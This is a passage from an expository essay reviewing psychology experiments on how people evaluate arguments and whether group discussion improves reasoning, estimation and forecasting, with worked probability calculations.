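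The researchers left out people who gave unusual or confused reasons. Of the rest, 19 had solved the puzzle and 166 had given the usual wrong answer. None of the 19 changed their minds after reading an argument for the wrong answer, while 65 of the 166 (39 per cent) changed theirs after reading an argument for the right one. Afterwards, 62 of those 65 could explain the solution correctly, so they had understood it rather than just copied it.

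People who were more sure of their wrong answer were no harder to persuade. Among the more confident half, 42 per cent changed their minds, compared with 36 per cent of the less confident half, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Three further tests addressed other explanations. When people saw an argument for each side, 21 of the 50 who had been wrong still switched. To test whether the good argument had merely sounded clever, the researchers changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person. This made "cannot be determined" correct and the earlier argument invalid, and only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded by it. To rule out the possibility that they had chosen unusually persuasive arguments, the researchers also drew arguments at random from those participants had written, and 41 of 83 people switched.

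Together, these tests are good evidence that people can recognise a sound argument against their own answer when they can check the argument themselves. They don't compare how people treat their own arguments with how they treat other people's, because the arguments were different.

### Judging your own argument in disguise

A fair comparison would have people judge the same argument, once as their own and once as a stranger's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, did this using choice blindness, a technique in which researchers secretly change a person's answer and see whether the person notices. Two of the researchers, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, had already used it to study moral opinions. They asked people to rate statements, such as one condemning any action that might harm the innocent, and then reversed some of the statements by sleight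 of hand. Many people missed the switch and then gave detailed arguments for the opposite of what they had just said they believed.

In the 2016 study, 237 Americans solved five logic problems online, choosing from five possible answers and explaining each choice. The researchers then showed them the problems again, each with an answer and an argument supposedly from another participant, and let them change their minds. For one of the problems, the researchers told people they had given an answer they hadn't given, and presented their real answer and argument as another participant's.

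When the researchers explained the trick afterwards, 53 per cent of people said they had noticed it. The main results concern the others, who rejected their own argument 56 per cent of the time. They rejected it more often when it supported a wrong answer (66 per cent) than when it supported the right one (41 per cent).

The effect of rejecting the argument depended on the person's original answer. Suppose Tom had chosen a wrong answer, but the screen told him he had chosen the right one. By rejecting the stranger's argument, he kept the right answer. Anna had chosen the right answer, but the screen told her she had chosen the most common wrong one, so if she rejected her own sound argument, she ended up wrong. Eighteen of the 44 people in Anna's position, about four in ten, gave up a right answer in this way after a false reminder of what they had chosen, whereas nobody in the bat-and-ball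 experiment gave one up after reading an argument against it. People can be demanding towards a good argument simply because they think it contradicts their own view.

Even so, the gap between 66 and 41 per cent suggests that they also noticed something about quality. In a second experiment, 174 people first gave fast, intuitive answers. They then had to justify their answers and could change them, but on the problem that mattered only 23 changed and 141 didn't. They gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones (13 and 17 per cent), so having to produce an argument didn't help them find their mistakes. They later saw their own arguments presented as someone else's. Those who didn't notice rejected 69 per cent of the arguments for wrong answers and 43 per cent of those for right ones, and the proportion of them with the right answer rose from 43 to 64 per cent.

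This also shows that people didn't improve just by seeing the problem again, since they had already seen it twice by the time they wrote their justifications. But a commentary from New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) notes that the results allow several interpretations, and Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests a sceptical one. The people who spotted the trick tended to be those who had done well on the problems, so the ones who remained may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. The false reminder also showed people a second answer, so Tom may have done better because he saw the right answer on the screen, whoever he thought had written the argument. The researchers could have tested this by giving some people the second answer while still telling them that the argument was their own. There seems to be no direct replication of the study,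 so its percentages rest on two online samples and one kind of logic problem.

### Strong opinions and the death penalty

Few people care whether Linda is married, but listeners have usually already made up their minds about moral questions and often care a great deal about the answer.

People can judge arguments better when they care about the subject. In a 1979 experiment by psychologists Petty and Cacioppo, students heard arguments for making all final-year students take a comprehensive exam. Some heard strong arguments, such as that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed one, while others heard weak arguments, such as that undergraduates should take the exams because graduate students had to. Students who would have to take the exam themselves were much more influenced by the strong arguments than by the weak ones. But they had a practical reason to get the answer right,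 which is different from having a conviction to defend.

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave two invented studies to 24 Stanford students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. One study found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that it doesn't. The students also read criticisms of both studies and rated how well each study had been done on a scale from -8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other -1.6. Opponents gave the deterrence study -2.1 and the other -0.3. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence for one's own view easily and to find fault with evidence against it. Both groups also said that their views had become more extreme after reading the same evidence.

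Mercier and Sperber reply that these students already had an opinion, so when asked to judge a study, they looked for arguments for or against it rather than really evaluating it. Edwards and Smith provided some independent support for this in 1996, when they found that people often spend longer on an argument if they disagree with its conclusion, and that most of that time goes into thinking of counterarguments. But if researchers call it evaluation whenever people judge fairly and production whenever they don't, no experiment could show that evaluation is biased. In his 2016 review, Mercier himself lists as an open question whether prior beliefs bias people's evaluation at the moment they hear an argument.

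Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the death penalty experiment with 118 people online. They found similarly biased ratings, and people again reported that their views had become more extreme. But Lord and his colleagues had shown everyone the same mixed evidence, with no comparison group, and had relied on people's own reports of how far their opinions had moved. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after people saw the evidence has found the two sides moving further apart.

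Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned people to read different combinations of studies, and found that beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence. Among people with moderate views, each study that found a deterrent effect raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by about the same amount. Among the 183 people with the most extreme views, a study against deterrence lowered belief by 0.31 points, while a study in favour raised it by 0.15, too little to distinguish from chance in so small a group. In another of their experiments, people with extreme views on the minimum wage also moved towards the position presented in a video, whichever side that was. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight corrections, none of which changes the article's conclusions.

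The biased ratings and the change in belief can both be real. A supporter of the death penalty may call a study badly designed and still become a little less sure that executions prevent murders. People's judgments of an argument are therefore an imperfect guide to how it affects their beliefs.

The experiment also measured support for the death penalty, which the studies changed much less than they changed beliefs about deterrence. Among people with moderate views, a study that found deterrence raised support by only 0.06 points, which could be chance, and a study that found none lowered it by 0.13. People who kept their position weren't necessarily being stubborn, because someone who supports the death penalty on the grounds that murderers deserve to die can accept that executions don't deter anyone and still have no reason to change her mind.

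### When people dislike the conclusion

Psychologists have long studied a related effect called belief bias, in which people tend to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion, whether or not the logic is good. In the classic experiments by Evans, Barston and Pollard, people were better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they found the conclusion unbelievable. Mercier and Sperber give "All fish are trout" as an example of a conclusion that makes people look for a way to disprove it. This fits the theory well, since disagreement seems to make people more demanding and more accurate.

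This doesn't seem to hold in politics. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) asked 112 Americans what they believed about topics such as abortion, gun control and affirmative action. They then showed participants a 75-word argument on each topic and asked them to rate, from 1 to 6, how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Half of the arguments were good, and the rest were inconsistent, with evidence against their own conclusion in the middle.

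People rated the good arguments 0.68 points higher on average than the inconsistent ones. Their ratings also rose by about 0.2 points with each step up the seven-point scale of belief in the conclusion, or 1.2 points from one end to the other, so belief often affected ratings more than quality did. On these averages, someone with the firmest possible views would rate an inconsistent argument for her own side about half a point above a good argument for the other side. The researchers found no sign that disagreement made people any better at telling good arguments from inconsistent ones.

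Deans-Browne and Singmann had reported the same pattern before. In one of their earlier experiments, belief had roughly three times the effect of argument quality, according to PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication, also by Deans-Browne and colleagues.

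The comparison of sizes is a little unfair, because it covers the whole range of belief but only a single step in argument quality. The inconsistent arguments still contained some real evidence for their conclusions, and worse ones would have produced a bigger gap. Letting prior belief count can also be rational, since someone with good grounds for thinking a conclusion false has some reason to suspect an argument for it, even if she can't yet say what is wrong with it. But neither point explains why disagreement didn't sharpen people's judgment here, when it does with logic problems. A possible reason is that a hostile reader can find a definite mistake in an invalid syllogism, but can find something to object to in nearly any argument about abortion, however good it is.

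Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people received equally strong arguments from sources they either highly trusted or highly distrusted. The source didn't seem to affect how they evaluated the arguments. If this result holds up, people can judge an argument fairly even when they distrust its source, but find this harder when they reject its conclusion.

Mercier thinks stubborn listeners do judge an argument objectively, but stay unconvinced because they then think of objections that nobody answers. He imagines Sarah and Martin discussing the apartments by text message. Martin makes a decent point for Brooklyn, Sarah sends back several objections, and then Martin loses access to his phone. Sarah may end up more in favor of Soho than before, even though she saw that his point was good. The people in all these experiments were in much the same position, since they read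 an argument alone and nobody replied to their objections.

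## Experiments in which groups solve problems with provable answers

In a group, somebody can answer a listener's objections or put the argument another way. The argumentative theory therefore predicts that more people will give up a wrong answer in discussion than the roughly four in ten who did so after reading one sound argument. This prediction is easiest to test with logic and arithmetic problems, because researchers can tell which answer is right and who had it before the discussion.

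### The four-card problem in groups

In 1998 Moshman and Geil gave the four-card problem to 143 college students. Thirty-two of them worked alone and the rest worked in 20 groups of five or six. Three of the 32 individuals (9 per cent) chose the right cards, compared with 15 of the 20 groups (75 per cent).

Ten of the groups started discussing the problem straight away, and seven solved it. In the other ten, the students first answered on their own, and eight groups solved it. A difference of one group is far too small to show that thinking alone first helps. But the individual answers showed Moshman and Geil what each student had believed before the discussion. Some groups found the right cards although none of their members had chosen them, so they can't have copied the answer from a member who knew it.

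Moshman and Geil concluded from the transcripts that the students had reasoned together, rather than imitating one another or giving in to pressure. Students changed their minds when somebody gave a good argument, and the groups usually built a more sophisticated set of arguments than most individuals did.

### What pooling answers would achieve

A group of five has five chances to include someone who can solve the problem. Groups should therefore beat individuals to some extent even if discussion only spreads an answer that one member already has. To see how much, suppose that each person has a 9 per cent chance of solving the problem, independently of the others.

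If a group of five went by majority vote, at least three members would have to be right. There are ten ways to choose which three, five ways to choose which four, and one way for all five to be right, so the chance of success is

10 × 0.09³ × 0.91² + 5 × 0.09⁴ × 0.91 + 0.09⁵ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 per cent. Voting would make groups much worse than individuals, because most people get this problem wrong.

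Now suppose instead that truth wins, meaning that the group adopts the correct answer as soon as one member has it. The group then fails only if every member is wrong. If there are n members and each has a chance p of being right, the chance that all of them are wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For five people this is 1 − 0.91⁵ = 1 − 0.624, or about 38 per cent. For six it is 1 − 0.91⁶ = 1 − 0.568, or about 43 per cent.

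So even if groups always adopted the right answer when a member had it, they would solve the problem only about two times in five, but Moshman and Geil's groups solved it three times in four. Most likely, people with different wrong answers can work out the right one together. Suppose one student picks the E alone and another picks the E and the 4. They disagree about the 4, and while explaining why it can't break the rule, they may notice that a card neither of them picked can.

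The 9 per cent figure is imprecise, though, because it comes from only three people out of 32. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 24 per cent, and if the true rate were 24 per cent, truth wins would predict success for 75 per cent of groups of five. The interval for the groups is also wide, from about 53 to 89 per cent, but it doesn't overlap with the one for individuals, so the experiment leaves little doubt that groups do better than individuals. It is much weaker evidence that groups do better than truth wins predicts. The successful groups in which no member started with the right answer are more convincing evidence of that than the overall percentage.

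### Argument or confidence

Even when one member has the right answer from the start, the others may accept it for some reason other than the argument. People who are right tend to be more confident, so a group that followed its most confident member would often be right.

Some experiments suggest that a confident member can lead a group to the wrong answer even when the right one can be proved. In 1997 Zarnoth and Sniezek gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. In 24 pairs the more confident person was right, and all 24 adopted that person's answer. In 12 pairs the more confident person was wrong, and seven of them adopted the wrong answer. Confidence also predicted influence better on problems with provable answers than on matters of judgment, although one might expect the opposite. In 2013 Aramovich and Larson used similar problems and found that confidence swayed people during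 the discussion whether or not the confident person was right. They also found that groups sometimes miss the right answer because the only person who has it is unsure of it and never mentions it.

Trouche and colleagues see a problem with such experiments, which Aramovich and Larson had raised themselves. Some people get a multiple-choice question right by luck, so they are unsure of their answer and have no argument for it. When they give way to someone more confident, the results make it look as if confidence beat a good argument, even though nobody made one. In their own group experiments, Trouche and colleagues therefore counted an answer as right only if the person could justify it.

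In one of these experiments, 98 students at the University of Neuchâtel tried the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick alone and rated their confidence. They then tried it again in groups of three to five, and finally tried two new puzzles alone. A few groups gave answers that were hard to classify. Among the rest, 19 of 87 students (22 per cent) solved the first puzzle alone, and 14 of 22 groups solved it together. Eleven groups contained at least one student who had already solved it, and all 11 adopted the right answer. In five of them, a single student persuaded companions who all had the same wrong answer. Four of the 11 adopted the right answer even though their most confident member had been wrong.

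The perfect score depends on one of the exclusions. A twelfth group also had a member with the right answer, but rejected it because "married" and "not married" may not cover everyone, for instance widowers. The researchers had good reason to leave this group out, since its members had understood the logic, but a decent argument had still led them to reject the expected answer.

The new puzzles tested whether students had understood the answer or merely deferred to a clever or confident classmate. One had the same structure as the original. The answer to the other was "cannot be determined", so a student who had only learned to say yes would get it wrong. Thirty-four of the 87 students (39 per cent) solved both, including 31 of the 55 whose groups had found the right answer to the first puzzle. But those 55 include the 19 who had solved the first puzzle alone. If all 19 also solved both new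 puzzles, then 12 of the other 36 did. So at least a third of the students who learned the answer from their group understood it well enough to use it elsewhere, though many of the rest may just have gone along with the others.

Trouche and colleagues then gave three arithmetic problems, each with a tempting wrong answer, to 151 French ten-year-olds. On two of them, the children behaved much like the adults. In 15 cases, a group included a child who had already solved the problem, and the group adopted the right answer in 14 of those cases. In 12 of the 15, no child with the right answer was the group's single most confident member, yet the groups still reached the right answer in 11 of those 12.

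Each class discussed two of the problems and heard the experimenter explain the third. Children solved 55 to 57 per cent of new versions of a problem after an explanation, and 23 to 39 per cent after a discussion. Those whose discussion group had included someone with the right answer solved 44 to 63 per cent. Children seem to have explained the solutions to each other about as well as the adult did. The adult's advantage was that every child in the class heard the right explanation.

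### When a proof doesn't persuade

The remaining arithmetic problem was a version of a puzzle that Maier and Solem used in 1952. A man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it again for $90. How much money does he make? The answer is −60 + 70 − 80 + 90 = $20, but many people say $10, because they think he lost $10 when he bought the horse back for more than he sold it for.

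The French children were given a story about a stamp collector instead of a horse trader. Thirteen groups included a child who had solved the problem, but only eight of those groups adopted the right answer. In four groups, the children with the right answer were, on average, less confident than the children who disagreed with them, and only one of those groups adopted the right answer. Johnson and Torcivia had found much the same in pairs of adults in 1967.

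So people can fail to accept an answer even when somebody in the group can prove it. A child who adds up the transactions has a proof, but the sum doesn't show what is wrong with subtracting the $10, so the others still have an argument that seems good to them. In the bat-and-ball problem, by contrast, anyone can check the tempting answer and see that it is wrong.

Discussion can also make answers worse, as Levin and Druyan found in 1993 with a physics problem they gave to schoolchildren. Trouche and colleagues reply that the problem depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, which 13-year-olds had presumably never encountered, so the children who were wrong may have had the more sensible arguments. This reply is fair, and it fits Laughlin's condition that the other group members must know enough to recognise a right answer. But it also means that a group can follow good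 arguments to a false conclusion if its members lack a concept they need.

A group may also fail because everyone in it agrees. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, gave 239 Argentinian students eight short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed logically. Individuals got 5.70 right on average and groups 6.07, a small gain that came entirely from valid arguments. On invalid arguments with believable conclusions, groups got about 50 per cent right and individuals 61 per cent. One of these arguments was that no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if every writer were a famous woman. Presumably the group members didn't doubt the conclusion, so they had little reason to look for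 the flaw.

In a later article, *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, Massolo and Traversi examined how such groups reach their answers. They report that "truth wins" fits best when the arguments are about ordinary facts, matching 79 per cent of the groups' answers, compared with 69 per cent for majority rule. Yet when only one member had been right beforehand, the group got the right answer just 27 per cent of the time, whereas "truth wins" predicts that it always would. The students had only two answers to choose from, so many of the lone right answers may have been guesses that the students couldn't defend.

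Massolo and Traversi also used arguments about abortion. Whether each conclusion followed was still a matter of logic, and groups again did better than individuals, with 77 per cent right against 67 per cent. But majority rule described the groups' answers better than "truth wins" did. The researchers suggest that students may have argued about abortion instead of logic, though they call this explanation highly speculative. The result also calls for caution because they calculated how well each rule fitted from all group answers for the factual arguments but only from correct ones for abortion. In addition, 92 per cent of the students favoured abortion rights, so most groups largely agreed about the subject itself.

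### Extra time, effort and seeing other people's answers

Groups usually spend longer on a problem than individuals do and may try harder, which could explain why they do better. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested these explanations by comparing groups that talked with groups that didn't. They recruited 226 first-year students in Lyon, in 12 classes averaging 19 people. The students worked alone on the bat-and-ball problem and the puzzle about Paul and Linda, writing down an answer after 20 seconds and again at each of the next four minutes. The researchers then told everyone to try to reach a consensus. In six classes the students could talk to the people sitting around them, and in the other six they could only look at their neighbours' answers in silence.

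Seeing other people's answers didn't help students in the silent classes. Right answers to the bat-and-ball problem increased slowly, no faster than when the students had been working alone, and right answers to the other puzzle didn't increase at all. In the classes that talked, right answers to both puzzles rose steeply. The right answer spread from two students through a class of 14, and from three through a class of 24, even though students with wrong answers most often rated their confidence at 10 out of 10. In one class, nobody had the right answer when the discussion began, and nobody found it.

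Extra time alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, though it did help a little with the bat-and-ball problem. The goal of reaching agreement doesn't explain it either, because both sets of classes had that goal. If students had been following the majority, the right answer would have disappeared in classes where so few people held it. But people who talk also reveal how confident they are, so this comparison can't separate the effect of argument from the effect of confidence.

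Claidière and colleagues dealt with confidence by using written arguments, as in the earlier experiments on single readers, but they passed the arguments from person to person. People online tried the puzzle about Paul and Linda and then read another participant's argument for the right answer. Some of those who had been wrong changed their minds and wrote their own arguments, which the researchers showed to the next set of people. This continued for eight generations, and the later arguments were as persuasive as the early ones. People weren't simply copying, because when some participants were shown an incomplete argument, only 26 were persuaded, but 18 of them then wrote a complete one.

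The experiment shows that people who have just been persuaded can explain the answer as well as whoever persuaded them. An answer can therefore spread through a crowd even if most people never speak to anyone who solved the problem alone. But the researchers selected only complete, correct arguments to pass on, so the experiment doesn't show that a good argument would survive outside the experiment.

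Groups of children do better at tasks that need reasoning but not at rote learning or copying, and other ways of motivating children, such as rewards, don't have the same effect. Mercier (2011), in *Reasoning Serves Argumentation in Children*, argues that these findings count against the idea that talking to other people simply makes everyone try harder, since that should improve all kinds of work.

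Much of this evidence comes from conservation tasks, which the psychologist Jean Piaget made famous. An adult pours water from a wide glass into a narrow one, and a young child typically says there is now more water because the level is higher. Children as young as six often improve at such tasks after discussing them with another child, and still do better when tested alone afterwards. Two children who make different mistakes can reach the right answer together, like the groups that solved the four-card problem when no member had solved it before.

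Children also seem to respond to the argument and not just to the person making it. In a 1975 experiment by Miller and Brownell, second graders were much more likely to give way to a child who understood conservation than to one who didn't. The children who understood conservation were no more persuasive than anyone else on other questions, which suggests that their classmates weren't deferring to them as clever or forceful.

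Group work in schools still often disappoints. The weaker pupils may let the strongest one solve the problem and learn nothing from it, unless the teacher rewards the group for what each member has learned. Mercier thinks this happens because pupils have no opinion to defend about most school subjects. That is plausible, but it is hard to test whether disagreement explains why some groups do better than others unless researchers find out beforehand who disagrees. Researchers did this in some of the conservation experiments by pairing children who had given different answers.

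### How well the result has held up

Moshman and Geil worked independently of Mercier and Sperber and published their experiment 13 years before the pair's main article. But Mercier co-wrote much of the later research, including the experiments in Neuchâtel and Lyon. He also helped test whether discussion works outside the West. Mercier, Deguchi and colleagues chose Japan because people often say that collectivist cultures disapprove of open disagreement. *The benefits of argumentation are cross-culturally robust* (2016) reports that Japanese groups did far better than individuals on the four-card problem. *Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population* (Castelain, Girotto and colleagues, 2016) reports the same kind of improvement among indigenous Maya in Guatemala, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on growing up in a rich Western society.

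Teams without Mercier have repeated the four-card experiment. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) found that competition between group members, like cooperation, could improve performance. *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) is by far the largest test, with 500 online conversations about the problem. The percentages below count only completely correct answers.

| Study | Alone | With discussion |
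|---|---|---|
| Moshman and Geil | 9% | 75% |
| Maciejovsky and Budescu | 9% | 50% |
| Mercier and colleagues, Japan | 20% | 63% |
| Karadzhov and colleagues, student volunteers | 19% | 57% |
| Karadzhov and colleagues, paid online workers | 11% | 32% |

Nearly all of the 1,579 people in DeliData were online workers, who were paid $2 for taking part and another $1 for a right answer. They chose their cards alone, then discussed the problem in a text chat, usually in groups of about three, and chose again. The researchers encouraged them to talk for five to seven minutes.

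Their gain was much smaller than Moshman and Geil's, probably partly because the groups were smaller and strangers in a short chat may not care much about the problem. The student volunteers exchanged more messages, 39 per conversation compared with 28, and did considerably better. The researchers discarded 160 conversations that were too short, were of poor quality or had too few active members, so the improvement among everyone who took part was probably even smaller.

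If each person has an 11 per cent chance of solving the problem, the truth-wins formula gives a 30 per cent chance (1 − 0.89³, rounded) that a group of three contains a solver. A similar proportion of people were right after the discussion, but in 44 per cent of the groups that ended with a right answer, nobody had started with one. Some groups evidently discovered the answer together, so in others a member who had it must have failed to persuade everyone.

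*The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford, 2024) found that groups improved more when their members started with a greater variety of answers. Variety predicted improvement better than the presence of a right answer did. The researchers gave partial credit for each card that people handled correctly, and the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.72. On this measure, a group that starts with a right answer has less room to improve, which may make having one look less useful than it was. The study also can't show that variety caused the improvement, because the researchers didn't assign people to groups by their answers. The finding does fit the argumentative theory, since people with different answers have something to argue about. Groups also considered more solutions when members asked each other for their reasons.

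Independent teams have confirmed that discussion helps people solve logic problems, though the size of the benefit varies widely. Laughlin's research on mathematical problems also supported "truth wins" long before the argumentative theory appeared. But the claim that one person with a good argument will nearly always persuade a more confident majority rests mainly on experiments by Mercier and his collaborators. Other teams' results are mixed, and are least favourable to it when people can be right without knowing why.

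Most people don't expect discussion to help as much as it does. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* (2015), Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked Americans, Indians, Japanese, European managers and psychologists who study reasoning to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the four-card problem. Every sample underestimated the improvement. People did so even after hearing the correct answer explained, or after solving the problem in a group themselves. The size of their error, however, depends on which groups their estimates are compared with. An estimate that 45 per cent of people would be right after a discussion would be far too low for Moshman and Geil's students, but too high for strangers in an online chat.

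## Group discussion when the answer cannot be proved in the room

Logic puzzles suit group discussion because whoever solves one can prove the answer to everyone else. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) looked at what happens without such a proof by testing three kinds of problem in the same experiment. Two problems were logical or mathematical, two asked for an estimate of a fact, and two were ethical.

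They ran the experiment in 2017 with 1,958 visitors to a science fair held in 11 French cities. The visitors sat in 33 groups averaging 59 people, and each group worked on a single problem. People first thought in silence for about five minutes and then discussed the problem with their neighbours, as in the Lyon classes that were allowed to talk. The discussion lasted ten minutes.

The logical problems were the puzzle about Paul and Linda and a French version of the bat-and-ball problem, with a baguette and a sweet. The share of right answers rose from 12 to 84 per cent on the first and from 41 to 91 per cent on the second. The right answer had a majority in only two of the 13 groups before discussion and in all 13 afterwards, so "truth wins" seems to hold even in a crowd of dozens.

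### Estimates as a middle case

For the factual problems, people estimated how many elevators the Empire State Building has (73) and how many goals players scored at the 2010 football World Cup (145). Anyone with a phone could look up the answers, but a woman who remembers that there are 73 elevators can't prove it to her group. In terms of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, the group doesn't have enough information. She can still argue that the building has about a hundred floors and thousands of people work there, so ten elevators could hardly be enough. That is a decent argument against ten, but it doesn't help the group choose between 60 and 90.

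Discussion brought people closer to the true figures, but silent thought did not. Ten minutes of discussion reduced the average person's error from 96 to 52 on the number of goals, but only from 55 to 48 on the number of elevators. The remaining error on the elevators was still large, since the correct answer is 73.

The groups' average answers are a separate matter, because a crowd's average can be good even when most of its members are far off. If the guesses are x₁ to xₙ and the true value is t, we can measure two things:

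- the average individual error, (|x₁ − t| + … + |xₙ − t|) / n
- the error of the average guess, |x̄ − t|

The error of the average guess is never larger than the average error of the individual guesses. The two are equal when all the guesses lie on the same side of the truth, and otherwise some of the errors cancel out.

Suppose the right answer is 145 goals, and three people guess 45, 145 and 245. Their guesses are off by 67 on average, but the average of their guesses is exactly right. If discussion moves them to 125, 145 and 165, their average error falls to 13, but the average guess is still 145 and can't improve. Now suppose three people guess 10, 20 and 30 elevators, and discussion persuades each of them to go up by seven. If the true number is at least 37, each guess gets seven closer to it, and so does the average.

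The real groups behaved much like this. Nearly everyone had guessed too few elevators, and discussion improved the average answer in all six groups that worked on that problem. On the World Cup problem, discussion mostly moved the extreme guesses toward the middle, and the average answer got better in two groups and worse in two.

Mercier and Claidière also checked whether people were only drifting towards the middle of the group. In nine of the ten groups with factual problems, people moved further towards the truth than towards the group's original average. The researchers infer that arguments caused this shift. The result is good evidence against simple conformity, but nobody recorded the conversations, so the cause might instead have been a few well-informed people who spoke with confidence.

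### The lost finger and the earthworms

In the ethical problems, participants decided how much money should go to someone who loses a little finger in an accident at work, and how much to someone who finds they have been eating earthworms in a restaurant meal. Mercier and Claidière expected discussion to have no more effect on these answers than silent thought, and used the problems as a control. They say the results confirmed this, but they warn against drawing any strong conclusion. On their reviewers' advice, they put the ethical results only in an online supplement.

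Their measure was also too crude to detect much. A single coder sorted the answers of 499 people by kind, such as a sum of money, a monthly allowance or the cost of medical treatment. The researchers left out the quarter or so that fitted none of the categories, then tracked how many people gave the kind of answer that had been most common before the discussion. A man who first awarded €1,000 for the finger, then raised it to €100,000 after hearing from a neighbour who plays the violin, would count as not having changed his answer, because both are sums of money. Equal numbers of people could also have switched to and from the most common kind of answer without affecting the total. Even if the amounts had moved, there would have been no true figure to compare them with. We can therefore learn a good deal about estimates from the experiment, but almost nothing about ethics.

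### Four small groups against 1,400 people

Mercier and Claidière took their factual problems from an experiment at a 2015 TEDx event in Buenos Aires, reported in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017). An audience of 5,180 people estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute per question. Afterward, everyone answered all eight again alone.

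People's own errors on the discussed questions fell by an average of 31 per cent. On the questions that nobody had discussed, averaging people's second answers reduced the error by less than 3 per cent compared with averaging their first, so a second attempt alone did little good. Averaging four of the answers that groups had agreed on gave about half the error of averaging 1,400 people's original guesses.

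It may seem odd that 20 people could beat 1,400. But averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person. Let b be the gap between the truth and what the whole population would guess on average, and let s be the standard deviation of the guesses, a measure of how widely they are spread. If m guesses are independent, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + s²/m

As m grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first does not change. With invented figures of b = 30 and s = 50, the result for 1,400 individuals is 900 + 1.8, or about 902, and another million people would barely improve it. If discussion cuts b to 10 and group answers are just as widely spread, four groups give 100 + 625 = 725, which is better.

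With the same figures, a single group's expected squared error would be 2,600, compared with 1,400 for the average of five separate individuals. Navajas and colleagues found that one or two group answers were no better than the average of five or ten original guesses. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but pushed different groups' answers further apart. The benefit therefore depended on combining several groups that had talked separately, so a committee that meets only once can't count on it.

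The researchers could use only 280 of the 946 groups, mostly because the others had missing members. They later repeated the experiment with 100 students in a laboratory and asked them how they had reached agreement. The students rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10 on average, higher than following whoever sounded most confident, though it is also the more flattering explanation. Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, finds the result compelling but points out that a minute isn't long for five people to discuss anything, and that the live event gives little insight into what the groups did.

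### How argument can help without a proof

*Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the experiment run in online chatrooms, where the transcripts show more of what such groups do. Navajas was again one of the researchers. They distinguish two ways of reaching an agreed estimate. People can combine their initial estimates, for instance by averaging them, or they can put those numbers aside and break the problem into parts. A group might think of the Eiffel Tower as a building with 100 floors, each 3.5 metres high, and arrive at 350 metres, which is 26 metres too high.

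In the first of three studies, 125 groups of four discussed questions for up to five minutes each. Groups that relied more on breaking the problem down made smaller errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.20). In the second, the researchers told 30 groups to break problems down and another 30 to share and combine their numbers. The groups that broke problems down did somewhat better, and their agreed answers beat 73 per cent of their members' original guesses, compared with 63 per cent for the other groups. In the third study everyone had to break problems down, but half the people worked alone, typing their reasoning into an empty chatroom. Those in groups improved considerably more. They also used phrases such as "too much" or "too little" more often, and people whose discussions contained more of these phrases made smaller errors afterwards.

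This suggests how argument can improve an answer that nobody can prove. Each step in the calculation is a small claim, and other people may know enough to challenge it. But in one of the transcripts, a sensible objection made the answer worse. A group had to estimate the number of steps inside the Obelisk in Buenos Aires. Somebody compared it to a building with 20 floors, and somebody suggested ten steps a floor, which makes 200. Another member thought 15 was more realistic, which makes 300, and they settled on 250. The true number is 206, but nobody in the chatroom had any way to tell that 200 was closer.

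### Forecasting in teams

Forecasts are harder still, because the answer doesn't exist yet when people discuss it. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, studied more than 2,000 volunteers in a two-year contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012.

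The researchers scored each forecast by adding up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. Someone who thinks an event 90 per cent likely scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to forecast alone, to forecast alone while seeing what others had predicted, or to work in online teams of up to 25. Seeing other people's forecasts helped, and working in a team helped more. Among people with no training in probability, the average scores (lower is better) for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question were 0.40 for those alone, 0.39 for those who saw others' forecasts and 0.33 for those in teams. In the second year, individuals scored 0.39 and teams 0.32.

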